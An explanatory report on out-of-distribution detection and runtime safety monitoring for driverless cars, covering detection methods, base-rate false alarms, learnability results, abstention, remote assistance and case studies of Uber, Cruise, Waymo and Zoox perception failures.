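A router chooses among situations that its developers have listed. In any other situation, it can at most detect that none of the listed ones fits, so that the car can slow down or ask for help. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. An out-of-distribution input comes from a source unlike the training data, such as an icy road when every training image shows a dry one.

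Most methods give each input a score for how unusual it looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unusual inputs but also causes more false alarms.

### Four ways to measure how unusual an input is

The simplest method uses the network's own confidence. A classifier turns its scores s_1 to s_C for the C possible classes into probabilities, and its confidence is the largest of these:

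confidence = largest value of e^(s_c) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_C))

With three classes and scores of 5, 1 and 0, the confidence is 98%. With scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, it is 51%, and the system might raise an alarm.

The probabilities always add up to 100% over the known classes, so the network has no way to output "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned only cats and dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane shares a feature that separates dogs from cats. Low confidence can also mislead, because an ordinary photograph that contains two objects has two reasonable labels. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet with several scores of this kind. When the threshold let through 95% of ordinary images, it also let through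 more than 60% of unusual ones on average.

A second method measures how far an input lies from the training data. It uses the network's features, the list of numbers z that the last layer receives. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

distance² = smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to ((z − μ_c)/σ)², so an input three standard deviations from the nearest class average scores 9.

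A distance score works only if the network's features differ between ordinary and unusual inputs, and training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The distance score ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On larger networks, keeping only the most useful features improved this measure by over 10 points on average. But the researchers needed the unusual images to choose those features, and the best choice for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

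A third method trains several networks and checks whether they disagree. Suppose two networks each give a shape on the road a 50% chance of being a pedestrian and a 50% chance of being a bin bag. Two others are both certain, but one says pedestrian and the other says bin bag. The average prediction is the same for both pairs, so we need a measure that separates doubt within each network from conflict between them:

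disagreement = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

If we measure uncertainty as entropy in bits, the first pair scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the second scores 1 − 0 = 1.

Disagreement between networks shows that the training data did not determine the answer. As the data grow, the networks' answers become more similar, even for objects that none of them has seen. Li and colleagues tested one network with many possible last layers and found that more training data made it worse at detecting unusual images, until it did about as poorly as with a single last layer. Developers who rely on disagreement as a warning could therefore lose it as they collect more data from ordinary driving.

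The fourth method uses examples of odd inputs to train the network to give every class the same probability when it receives one. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved the detection of most kinds of new object. However, it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions, because the network had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of images. A developer can instead add a class called "other". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then put bottles and cans in that class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which look more like porcupines. Odd objects on the road have little in common with one another, so training on some of them may do little to help the network detect others.

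Modeling the ordinary data directly and flagging whatever is improbable can rank inputs badly, even if the model is perfect. Li and colleagues use an example in which ordinary values follow N(0,1) and unusual ones follow N(2,1). The perfect model treats −2 and +2 as equally improbable, although +2 is much more likely to be an unusual case. It ranks a random unusual value as stranger than a random ordinary one 85.5% of the time. Treating larger values as stranger raises this to 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires already knowing where the unusual values lie.

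### Rare, unusual and wrong are different things

Koopman describes three ways in which a road surface might be missing from the training data. If the data cover dry and wet roads, a damp road lies between the two, and a frozen or flooded road lies far outside both. Spilled oil on a dry road is harder to categorize because it is part of the normal driving that the data were supposed to represent, but it is so rare that the data contain no example.

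Strictly speaking, an out-of-distribution detector should not flag the oil, because the oil comes from the same source as the rest of the data. A real detector can compare the oil only with recorded examples, so it may flag it anyway, but then it will probably also flag many harmless scenes that are missing from the recordings. The oil may also change the camera image too little to raise any detector's score.

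Koopman prefers to define an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not it is rare in the world. A heavy coat is an edge case for a car trained only in summer. He adds that every mistake a driverless car makes is an edge case by definition, unless equipment is defective. That goes too far, since networks also make mistakes on examples they were trained on. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports a network that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

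Some researchers argue that a safety monitor should look for inputs that the model gets wrong, and that looking for unusual inputs is only a rough substitute. To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which flagged every image from a foreign dataset and none from the model's own. When the foreign images showed entirely new classes, the detector typically still missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because those errors were on images from the model's own dataset.

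The gap would be far larger on the road, because new classes caused most of the errors in these tests. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is unusual, and the model gets all of those scenes and 1% of ordinary ones wrong. A perfect detector of unusual scenes would catch only about 0.1% of the errors. If the model got one ordinary scene in 100,000 wrong, the same detector would catch half of them. Detecting unusual inputs therefore becomes more useful as a system improves on common cases.

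Many unusual inputs also cause no errors. When Guérin and colleagues made images progressively brighter, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious point at which such images become out-of-distribution, and a monitor that rejected every image at the brightness where accuracy was 80.4% would discard about four correct answers for every error. These experiments used older networks, but the distinction between unusual inputs and inputs that cause errors applies to any model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts it for aircraft that use cameras to land.

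### Why most alarms are false

Rare situations make alarms unreliable even when the detector itself seems accurate. Let p be the share of scenes that are unusual, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary scenes that it wrongly flags. Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

If one scene in 100,000 is unusual, ten million scenes include 100 unusual ones. A detector that catches 95% of them will have these results:

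| Ordinary scenes wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 99,999 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 95 | 100 | about half |

The router in the previous section faced the same difficulty.

Requiring several alarms in a row helps if false alarms occur by chance. If the detector must flag three successive frames, and its errors are independent from frame to frame, it still catches 86% of unusual scenes but wrongly flags only one ordinary scene in a million. About 90% of its alarms are correct. But if a cause that persists across frames makes it flag one ordinary scene in 1,000, only about 1 alarm in 120 is correct, even if all other false alarms are eliminated.

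*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that two earlier methods mistook tree trunks in forests for unknown objects. A car with such a detector could raise false alarms all along a forest road. The paper's own method avoids this error in the scenes shown and detects unfamiliar objects such as armchairs and fallen branches.

### How well do detectors do on road scenes?

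Recent detectors do much better on road images than one might expect from the 60% miss rate for ordinary photographs. They usually mark each pixel as ordinary or unusual, and researchers report the percentage of ordinary pixels that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unusual ones.

SegmentMeIfYouCan is a standard road benchmark with one track for varied unusual objects and another for obstacles. On the unusual-object track, *LARAD* (2026), which uses the layout of the scene, wrongly flags 2.51% of ordinary pixels, and it reports 1.98% for the competing method UNO. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) wrongly flags 2.89% without retraining. *OoDDINO* (2025) first looks for whole unusual objects and then refines the result pixel by pixel. The table shows the effect of adding this to two existing methods, RPL and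 RbA. The figure for RbA alone comes from *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025).

| Test | Existing method | Alone | With OoDDINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, varied objects | RPL | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | RPL | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| RoadAnomaly | RPL | 17.74% | 4.78% |
| RoadAnomaly | RbA | 4.92% | 2.11% |

We can't put these percentages into the base-rate formula, because they count pixels instead of scenes. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of pixels might mark a small patch in every image or the whole of one image in 50. Marking a patch in every image would raise a false alarm in every scene. The software could prevent this by ignoring small patches, but then it might also ignore small obstacles. Small obstacles are already a weakness of *LARAD*, which performed less well on a test with many very small objects.

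RoadAnomaly has only 60 images. By the rule of three, even a detector that handled all 60 correctly could fail on up to 5% of similar scenes. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks score only the road and pavement, so mistakes on buildings, sky and vegetation don't count. A car that processes the full image would raise false alarms there.

Nobody has a representative sample of unknown situations. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary data and compare detectors, but they can't state what share of all unknown situations a detector will catch. Simple checks on known limits are easier to assess. In one of the paper's examples, half of the out-of-scope cases arise because someone drives a car outside Germany, the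 only country it was designed for. If a location check catches 99% of those, it catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases, even if nothing detects the rest.

### When can a detector learn what is unusual?

Theory explains why no detection method works everywhere. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider a detector trained only on ordinary examples. They call detection learnable if, for every combination of ordinary and unusual data that might arise, a single training method approaches the lowest error possible for that type of detector as the number of training examples grows.

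They prove that this is impossible in two broad cases:

- **Ordinary and unusual inputs may overlap.** Suppose the same dark shape could be an ordinary bin bag or an unknown object. The best answer depends on how often each occurs, and the training data contain no information about the unknown object. If any combination of data is possible, detection is not learnable for any type of detector that has a real choice to make.
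- **They never overlap, but the detector has limited complexity.** Limited complexity normally makes learning possible. Here it is not enough if the detector could in principle flag any given input, and could also accept infinitely many inputs as ordinary. The ordinary examples then leave too many possibilities for where the unusual inputs lie.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally have limited complexity in this sense. For the basic type of network that Fang and colleagues analyse, detecting unusual inputs that don't overlap with familiar ones is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but too large for this to help much in practice.

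The proofs are about a guarantee covering every possible kind of unusual data, so they don't rule out good results on particular kinds. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable when unusual images clearly differ from ordinary ones in both content and style. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they extend the impossibility results to detectors that only rank inputs from ordinary to unusual. They conclude that developers will need different methods for different settings.

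Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for milder conditions. They showed that a lack of overlap between ordinary and unusual inputs isn't enough, even for detectors of unlimited complexity. They found that detection does become learnable if every unusual input is at least some known distance from all ordinary ones. The detector can then accept inputs within that distance of a training example and reject all others. This rule never accepts an unusual input, and its false alarms decline as the training examples cover more of the ordinary data. But the number of examples it needs may have no fixed limit unless the ordinary data occupy a region of limited size.

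In a long tail, those false alarms could decline very slowly. If every ordinary situation is far from all the others, the rule flags every one missing from the training data, and its false-alarm rate falls as slowly as the error rate of Hutter's learner. Generalisation could make the rate fall faster, but only if the detector can identify which new situations resemble old ones in the ways that matter.

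### Declining to answer

A system that suspects it is wrong can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer and uses a fallback instead. Two quantities describe the trade-off:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

error rate when answering = wrong answers / cases answered

In an invented set of 10,000 scenes, the system makes 75 errors. It makes 9 in the 9,000 scenes where it is most confident, 36 in the next 900, and 30 in the 100 where it is least confident.

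| Scenes it answers | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 75 | 0.75% |
| All but the least confident 100 | 99% | 45 | 0.45% |
| Only the most confident 9,000 | 90% | 9 | 0.10% |

The first 100 abstentions remove 30 errors, or one for every three or four scenes. The next 900 remove 36, or one for every 25. The system makes the last 9 errors with high confidence, and it could avoid them only by abstaining on many more scenes that it would have got right. Reproducible failures are often high-confidence errors, because a network that never learned to detect road workers in yellow jackets may miss them and report an empty road with high confidence.

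The best threshold depends on costs. A system should abstain whenever

probability of an error × cost of the error > cost of the fallback

Alarms can therefore be useful even if they are rarely right. If a collision is 5,000 times as bad as briefly slowing down, and slowing down would prevent it, a car should slow whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 5,000. An alarm that is right 1 time in 1,050 easily meets that threshold if ignoring a correct alarm would cause a collision. If the fallback is instead a full stop in a busy lane, and that is 50 times as bad as slowing, the chance must exceed 1 in 100, and the same alarm falls short. The rule also requires accurate probabilities, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases.

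### Acting safely without naming the object

A car can sometimes avoid an object without identifying it. Lidar and radar can show that something is on the road ahead without classifying it, and the car can then brake or steer around it. Such a general obstacle detector could work for the truck whose load of trees hides its body, even if the classifier has no suitable label.

An obstacle detector that doesn't identify objects may not distinguish a plastic bag from a rock, so the car may brake for both. It may miss spilled oil, which doesn't stick up from the road. It also can't tell the car that a worker is holding a portable stop sign, so the car may avoid hitting the worker but still misread the instruction.

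Software can also estimate whether a perception error matters to the car's plan. Missing a parked car on the far side of the road may change nothing, while missing one that is about to cross the car's path could be fatal. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, mainly from MIT and Nvidia, built a monitor on this idea:

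1. Another part of the system notices an inconsistency, for instance that radar reports an obstacle which the camera missed.
2. The monitor constructs an alternative scene that includes the obstacle.
3. It draws 1,000 samples of what might happen next in each scene and calculates how risky each is for the car's planned path.
4. It compares the risk A in the scene the system first reported with the risk B in the alternative.

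The comparison uses the probability

P(B > θ, given that A ≤ θ)

Here θ is a level that A rarely exceeds, such as its 99th percentile. A high probability means the error hides a danger that the original scene didn't show. The monitor raises an alarm if this probability is above 90% with at least 90% confidence.

Antonante and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 simulated perception failures, 24 of which led to a collision. The monitor caught 22 of the 24 and raised false alarms for 5 of the 76 harmless failures. On average, it gave its first warning 4.7 seconds before the collision and took 0.29 seconds to run. A comparison method, which assumes other road users might steer towards the car, caught 23 collisions but, judging by its reported scores, raised false alarms for 71 of the harmless failures.

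These results depend on the first two steps working, which the experiment assumed. It generated the alternative scenes by adding small random errors to the true scene. If the camera, radar and lidar all missed a fallen rider, there would be no inconsistency to detect and the monitor would never start. The high share of dangerous failures in the test also made more of the monitor's alarms correct. About a quarter of the failures were dangerous, and 81% of alarms were right. If only one failure in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1 alarm in 70 would be right at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

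### The cost of stopping too often

Antonante and colleagues built their monitor because perception failures are so frequent that a safety manoeuvre for each one would make a car's performance unacceptable. In the base-rate example, if a scene lasts ten seconds, a car that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes has a false alarm about every 17 minutes of driving, but meets an unusual scene only once in about 280 hours. Stopping at every alarm would delay passengers, block traffic and risk a rear-end collision.

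Slowing down is less disruptive. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 30 to 20 miles an hour cuts it by more than half, and the car also gains time to collect more sensor data. It can speed up again if the alarm stops. But slowing down doesn't determine what the car should do next, so robotaxi companies also employ remote assistants.

Koopman thinks that robotaxis could not currently operate in general use without remote assistants, and lists four conditions for remote assistance to work. The car must detect when it needs help. The assistant must understand the scene, which may require knowing what happened before the call, such as whether a pedestrian lying on the ground was struck or tripped. The assistant must also have enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem. Finally, there must be safeguards against the assistant's mistakes. For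 example, if a car requests help because it can't identify the colour of a traffic light, it can't correct a wrong answer.

Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds, so it must usually stop or drive very slowly until help arrives.

False alarms also take up the assistants' time. With the figures above, a fleet of 1,000 cars would send about one needless request per second. If each request took 30 seconds, about 30 assistants would be busy at any moment, almost entirely with ordinary scenes. A power cut that darkened traffic lights across a city could make many cars request help at once, and Koopman urges companies to plan staffing for such surges.

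### Models that reason about the scene

Vision-language models are another way to handle unusual scenes. Because they learn from large collections of images and text, they may describe a combination of objects that no driving dataset has labelled, and work out a sensible response. Three companies are developing this approach, and each has a commercial interest in its success.

Motional, which develops driverless cars, has released training data for such models. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) describes 20,000 clips of rare situations, totaling about 105 hours, which the company selected from 10,000 hours of driving. The 247,000 annotations cover where objects are, why a particular action is right, and what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. The last of these could help a model learn about dangerous actions that the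 drivers avoided. Kannan, who leads autonomy technology at Motional, says the data enable better planning but gives no figures for a trained model's accuracy or speed.

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* describes a model that writes out a short chain of reasoning before it plans a path. On difficult cases, its planning was up to 12% more accurate than that of a model that predicted only the path. It ran in a car with a delay of 99 milliseconds. A car at 30 miles an hour moves about 1.3 metres in that time, so the delay need not prevent such a model from driving. But average accuracy on difficult cases doesn't measure how often the model fails to detect that a case is difficult.

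Mobileye separates quick decisions from slower reasoning. *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports how Shashua, then the company's chief executive, described this design to investors. The fast layer steers and brakes dozens of times a second. The slow layer interprets the scene and can make the fast layer's driving policy more cautious, for instance by ruling out overtaking. Shashua said the slow layer is not critical to safety, so it could even run on remote computers. He gave no measured results.

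One of his examples is a police officer who blocks a lane and signals the car to wait or change course. The fast layer treats the officer as an obstacle, while the slow layer should recognise a person giving an instruction. This division works if the car can safely wait for the slow layer's output. If the officer is waving the car away from an oncoming vehicle, the car would travel 27 metres during a two-second delay at 30 miles an hour.

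Whether such models remove the need to recognise an unusual situation depends partly on when they run. If the car runs a reasoning model only after another component raises an alarm, that component still has the base-rate problem, and the model never receives the scenes that component misses. If the model runs all the time, it doesn't depend on a separate alarm, but it must itself detect that a worker is holding the stop sign. Recognition then happens inside the model, where developers may find it harder to test separately.

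The models may well perform that step better than older detectors, though the one that Qi and Wang tested often got objects' positions wrong before further training. False recognition also matters. If officers direct traffic in one scene in 100,000, a model that wrongly detects such an instruction in one ordinary scene in 10,000 will do so about ten times for every scene with a real officer.

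## What happened when driverless cars misread situations on the road?

In May 2026, a Waymo car reached a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. It recognised the officer's signal and stopped at the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. Once they had passed, the car drove on without a new signal and collided with another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction while something blocked the car's view of the officer.

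This car had detected the officer and read the signal correctly. Others have failed at an earlier step, when they did not detect an object or misclassified it. Accident investigations and recall filings often show which step failed, and therefore what might have prevented the failure. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA. For a driverless car, the remedy is usually a software update. The company writes the report, so Waymo's filings are its own account of its faults.

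### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published the official account as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

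The car had radar, lidar and a camera. Fortune (2019) reported that the radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, before she had entered the car's lane, and that the software classified her as a vehicle. The lidar then detected her repeatedly. The software switched its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and restarted its tracking with each switch, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It labelled her a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the car could no longer brake safely and avoid her, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it needs about 23 metres to stop even when braking hard.

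Restarting the tracking did so much damage because software works out an object's speed from its earlier positions:

speed = change in position / time between the two measurements

After a restart, the software has only one position, so it cannot calculate a speed. The next few measurements help only a little. If each measured position has a random error of about 10 centimetres, the error in the speed is about 14 centimetres divided by the time between measurements. Over a tenth of a second, that is 1.4 metres per second, as fast as a person walks, so the software can't tell a walking person from a stationary object. Over two seconds, the error is only 7 centimetres per second.

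The labels also caused a problem because the software used an object's class to predict where it would go, and it assigned no likely destination to anything labelled "other". It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to *Blind Spot*, the model used being near a crosswalk as one of the clues to recognise pedestrians, and Fortune quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Being near a crosswalk is usually a reliable clue, like the water that helps a network recognise boats, but such clues fail in rare cases.

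However, the software did not need to label Herzberg correctly. If it had kept her earlier positions each time it changed the label, they would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane, which is reason enough to slow down.

The human backup also failed. Police determined that the safety operator had been watching a television programme while operating the car. Short (2019) reports in *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* that, five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. After the crash, Uber put two operators in each car, gave them more training, improved how the software detected and tracked pedestrians and cyclists, and enabled automatic emergency stops.

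Uber claimed that the revised cars would avoid the same situation, but it sold its self-driving unit less than three years after the crash, before the revised software had been driven enough to test the claim. The NTSB also found two other accidents in which Uber's cars might not have identified an object in the road.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman notes in his study of the case that Cruise released Exponent's 86-page analysis with redactions.

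The sequence was as follows:

1. Before the first collision, the Cruise car correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the human-driven vehicle, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.
2. The pedestrian then fell out of view of the lidar's object detection. The car hit her, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.
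3. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a wide-angle camera on the car's left side until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024).
4. The software classified the collision as a side impact, although the car had hit her with its front.
5. For that type of collision, the software made the car pull over. It moved about 20 feet at 7.7 miles an hour and dragged her underneath.
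6. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but an error in its estimated location hid this from the software.

Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA attributes the error to the collision detection subsystem, which determined whether the car stayed still or pulled over after a crash, based on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, since a stopped car blocks traffic and another driver may hit it. According to the filing, the subsystem could select the wrong response when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

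The rule for abstention also applies to moving off after a collision. A car should pull over only if

probability that a person is under the car × harm of dragging them < harm of blocking the lane

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay still unless the probability of dragging someone is below 1 in 10,000. This car had been tracking a nearby pedestrian, lost her, and then registered an impact. Those facts put the probability far above 1 in 10,000, even without the images of her legs. But the subsystem based its response on how it classified the impact, and apparently gave too little weight to the chance that the classification was wrong.

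Cruise recalled the software to correct this response. On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told officials at a meeting the morning after the crash that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to Electrek, more than 100 employees already knew the full extent of what had happened. General Motors ended its robotaxi programme in December 2024, before the cars returned to driverless service, so nobody knows whether the correction would have worked on the road.

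### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo kept driving after its recalls, so its later incidents show what happened after the fixes. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car that stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle at which the car approached. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

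The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by early December in which Waymo's self-driving cars passed stopped school buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it passed the bus.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, giving a different cause from its explanation of the Atlanta video. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an update dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After a car stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with its lights flashing, the new prediction method could wrongly identify the car as holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. An older feature, designed to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses,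 then made the car drive on.

The older feature had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. The fault appeared only when that feature acted on the new predictions, so a test of either part alone might have missed it. A chain of parts can fail in this way even when the perception system detects the bus and the car initially responds correctly.

The first known event occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October while examining a rise in such events. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the update. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

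The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 23 and Atlanta's schools nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). At least four of the Austin violations came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

One of them had a cause that the August update does not explain. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. These details come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026),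 a preliminary account that may change.

The car stopped and asked for help, as a cautious system should when in doubt. But it had no effective protection against a wrong answer, the weakness Koopman identified with his example of a traffic light. Poor visibility is unlikely to explain the assistant's mistake, because it was daylight and the weather was clear. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

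In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents identified in its original investigation had happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and police don't cite every violation.

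Incident totals also don't measure how much the update helped, because they depend on how many buses the cars met and how thoroughly people looked for violations. There is no proper comparison with human drivers either. CBS News quotes Waymo's safety chief, who was confident that the company's cars do better around school buses and mentioned more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times that group met a stopped bus.

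The cars passed stopped school buses for at least three reasons: the signals were hidden, the software made a wrong prediction, or a person gave a wrong answer. A developer who searched for the scenario "stopped school bus" would find all three problems, but fixing the prediction did not fix the other two.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo suspended service in May 2026 because of problems at freeway construction sites. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 cases in April and May in which cars entered closed roads or lanes. Tiền Phong, citing a later recall filing, reports 11 more cases in the autumn.

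| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered | What they drove past | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of and respond to closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Cones marking a closed lane | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software between 16 and 29 June |
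| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles | Limited where the cars could drive |
| 9 November | 3 | Cones | Imposed further limits on 10 and 11 November |

The filing attributes the May events to one or both of two causes. Some cars may not have recognised the construction zone. Others may have recognised it but driven between the cones because they gave priority to avoiding another hazard. The filing does not report how many cars each cause affected. A passenger whose car drove through a construction site in May said it sped up despite signs, lights and police ahead, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

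The June update addressed both causes. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave the cars better information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction site on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered sites where people were working, despite earlier corrections. Waymo stopped driverless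 freeway service in other states too. On 19 November, it filed two new recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where officers direct traffic. It was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

None of these entries caused a collision or an injury. The update may have reduced the failure rate considerably, but this cannot be checked because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly. The update did not eliminate the failure, and the entries on 9 November came three days after Waymo had restricted where its cars could drive. Such restrictions can keep cars away only from closures that the company knows about or can predict, so the cars must still recognise the rest themselves.

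### Which step failed, and would a specialist have helped?

Two more recalls from 2026 show the difference between detecting and understanding. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding while it developed a final remedy.

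On 20 June, an empty car run by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox drove into heavy smoke that hid the scene of a fire, braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) attributes this to software that may not detect heavy smoke. Zoox found no other such event and updated its 105 affected vehicles in July.

| Case | What the car had registered | What went wrong | Type of failure |
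|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, smoke | Not the smoke | Drove into a fire scene | Not detected |
| Uber, Tempe | A moving object, 5.6 seconds before impact | Changed its label and lost its path | Detected but misclassified |
| Cruise, San Francisco | The pedestrian before impact, her legs briefly afterwards | Lost track of her and misjudged the collision | Lost, then misclassified |
| Waymo, school buses before the update | A stopped bus | Drove on to avoid holding it up | Situation not understood |
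| Waymo, school bus on 12 January | A bus that might have active signals | Acted on a wrong answer | Misclassified, by a person |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Unclear, and probably different in each event | Missed the closure or gave it too little priority | Misclassified or not understood |
| Waymo, flood | Water that might be too deep | Slowed but didn't stop | Situation not understood |
| Waymo, police officer | The officer and the signal to stop | Did not keep to the signal | Situation not understood |

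Only the Zoox case was simply a failure to detect something. In several of the cases, a better object detector would not have been enough. These cases have unusually clear public accounts, so they don't show how common each type of failure is.

In the Tempe crash, the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, so a router that chose specialist models by an object's label would not have chosen one for pedestrians away from crosswalks. It would have been simpler to retain her path history when her label changed and to slow for anything about to enter the lane, which would also have covered objects that nobody had listed.

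Cruise could have used a specialist model trained to detect people touching or underneath the car from the side camera's images. Real examples are extremely rare, so developers would have to stage or generate them. A written rule that kept the car still after a collision if a nearby pedestrian was now missing might have been enough. Either the model or the rule would have had to override the subsystem that made the car pull over.

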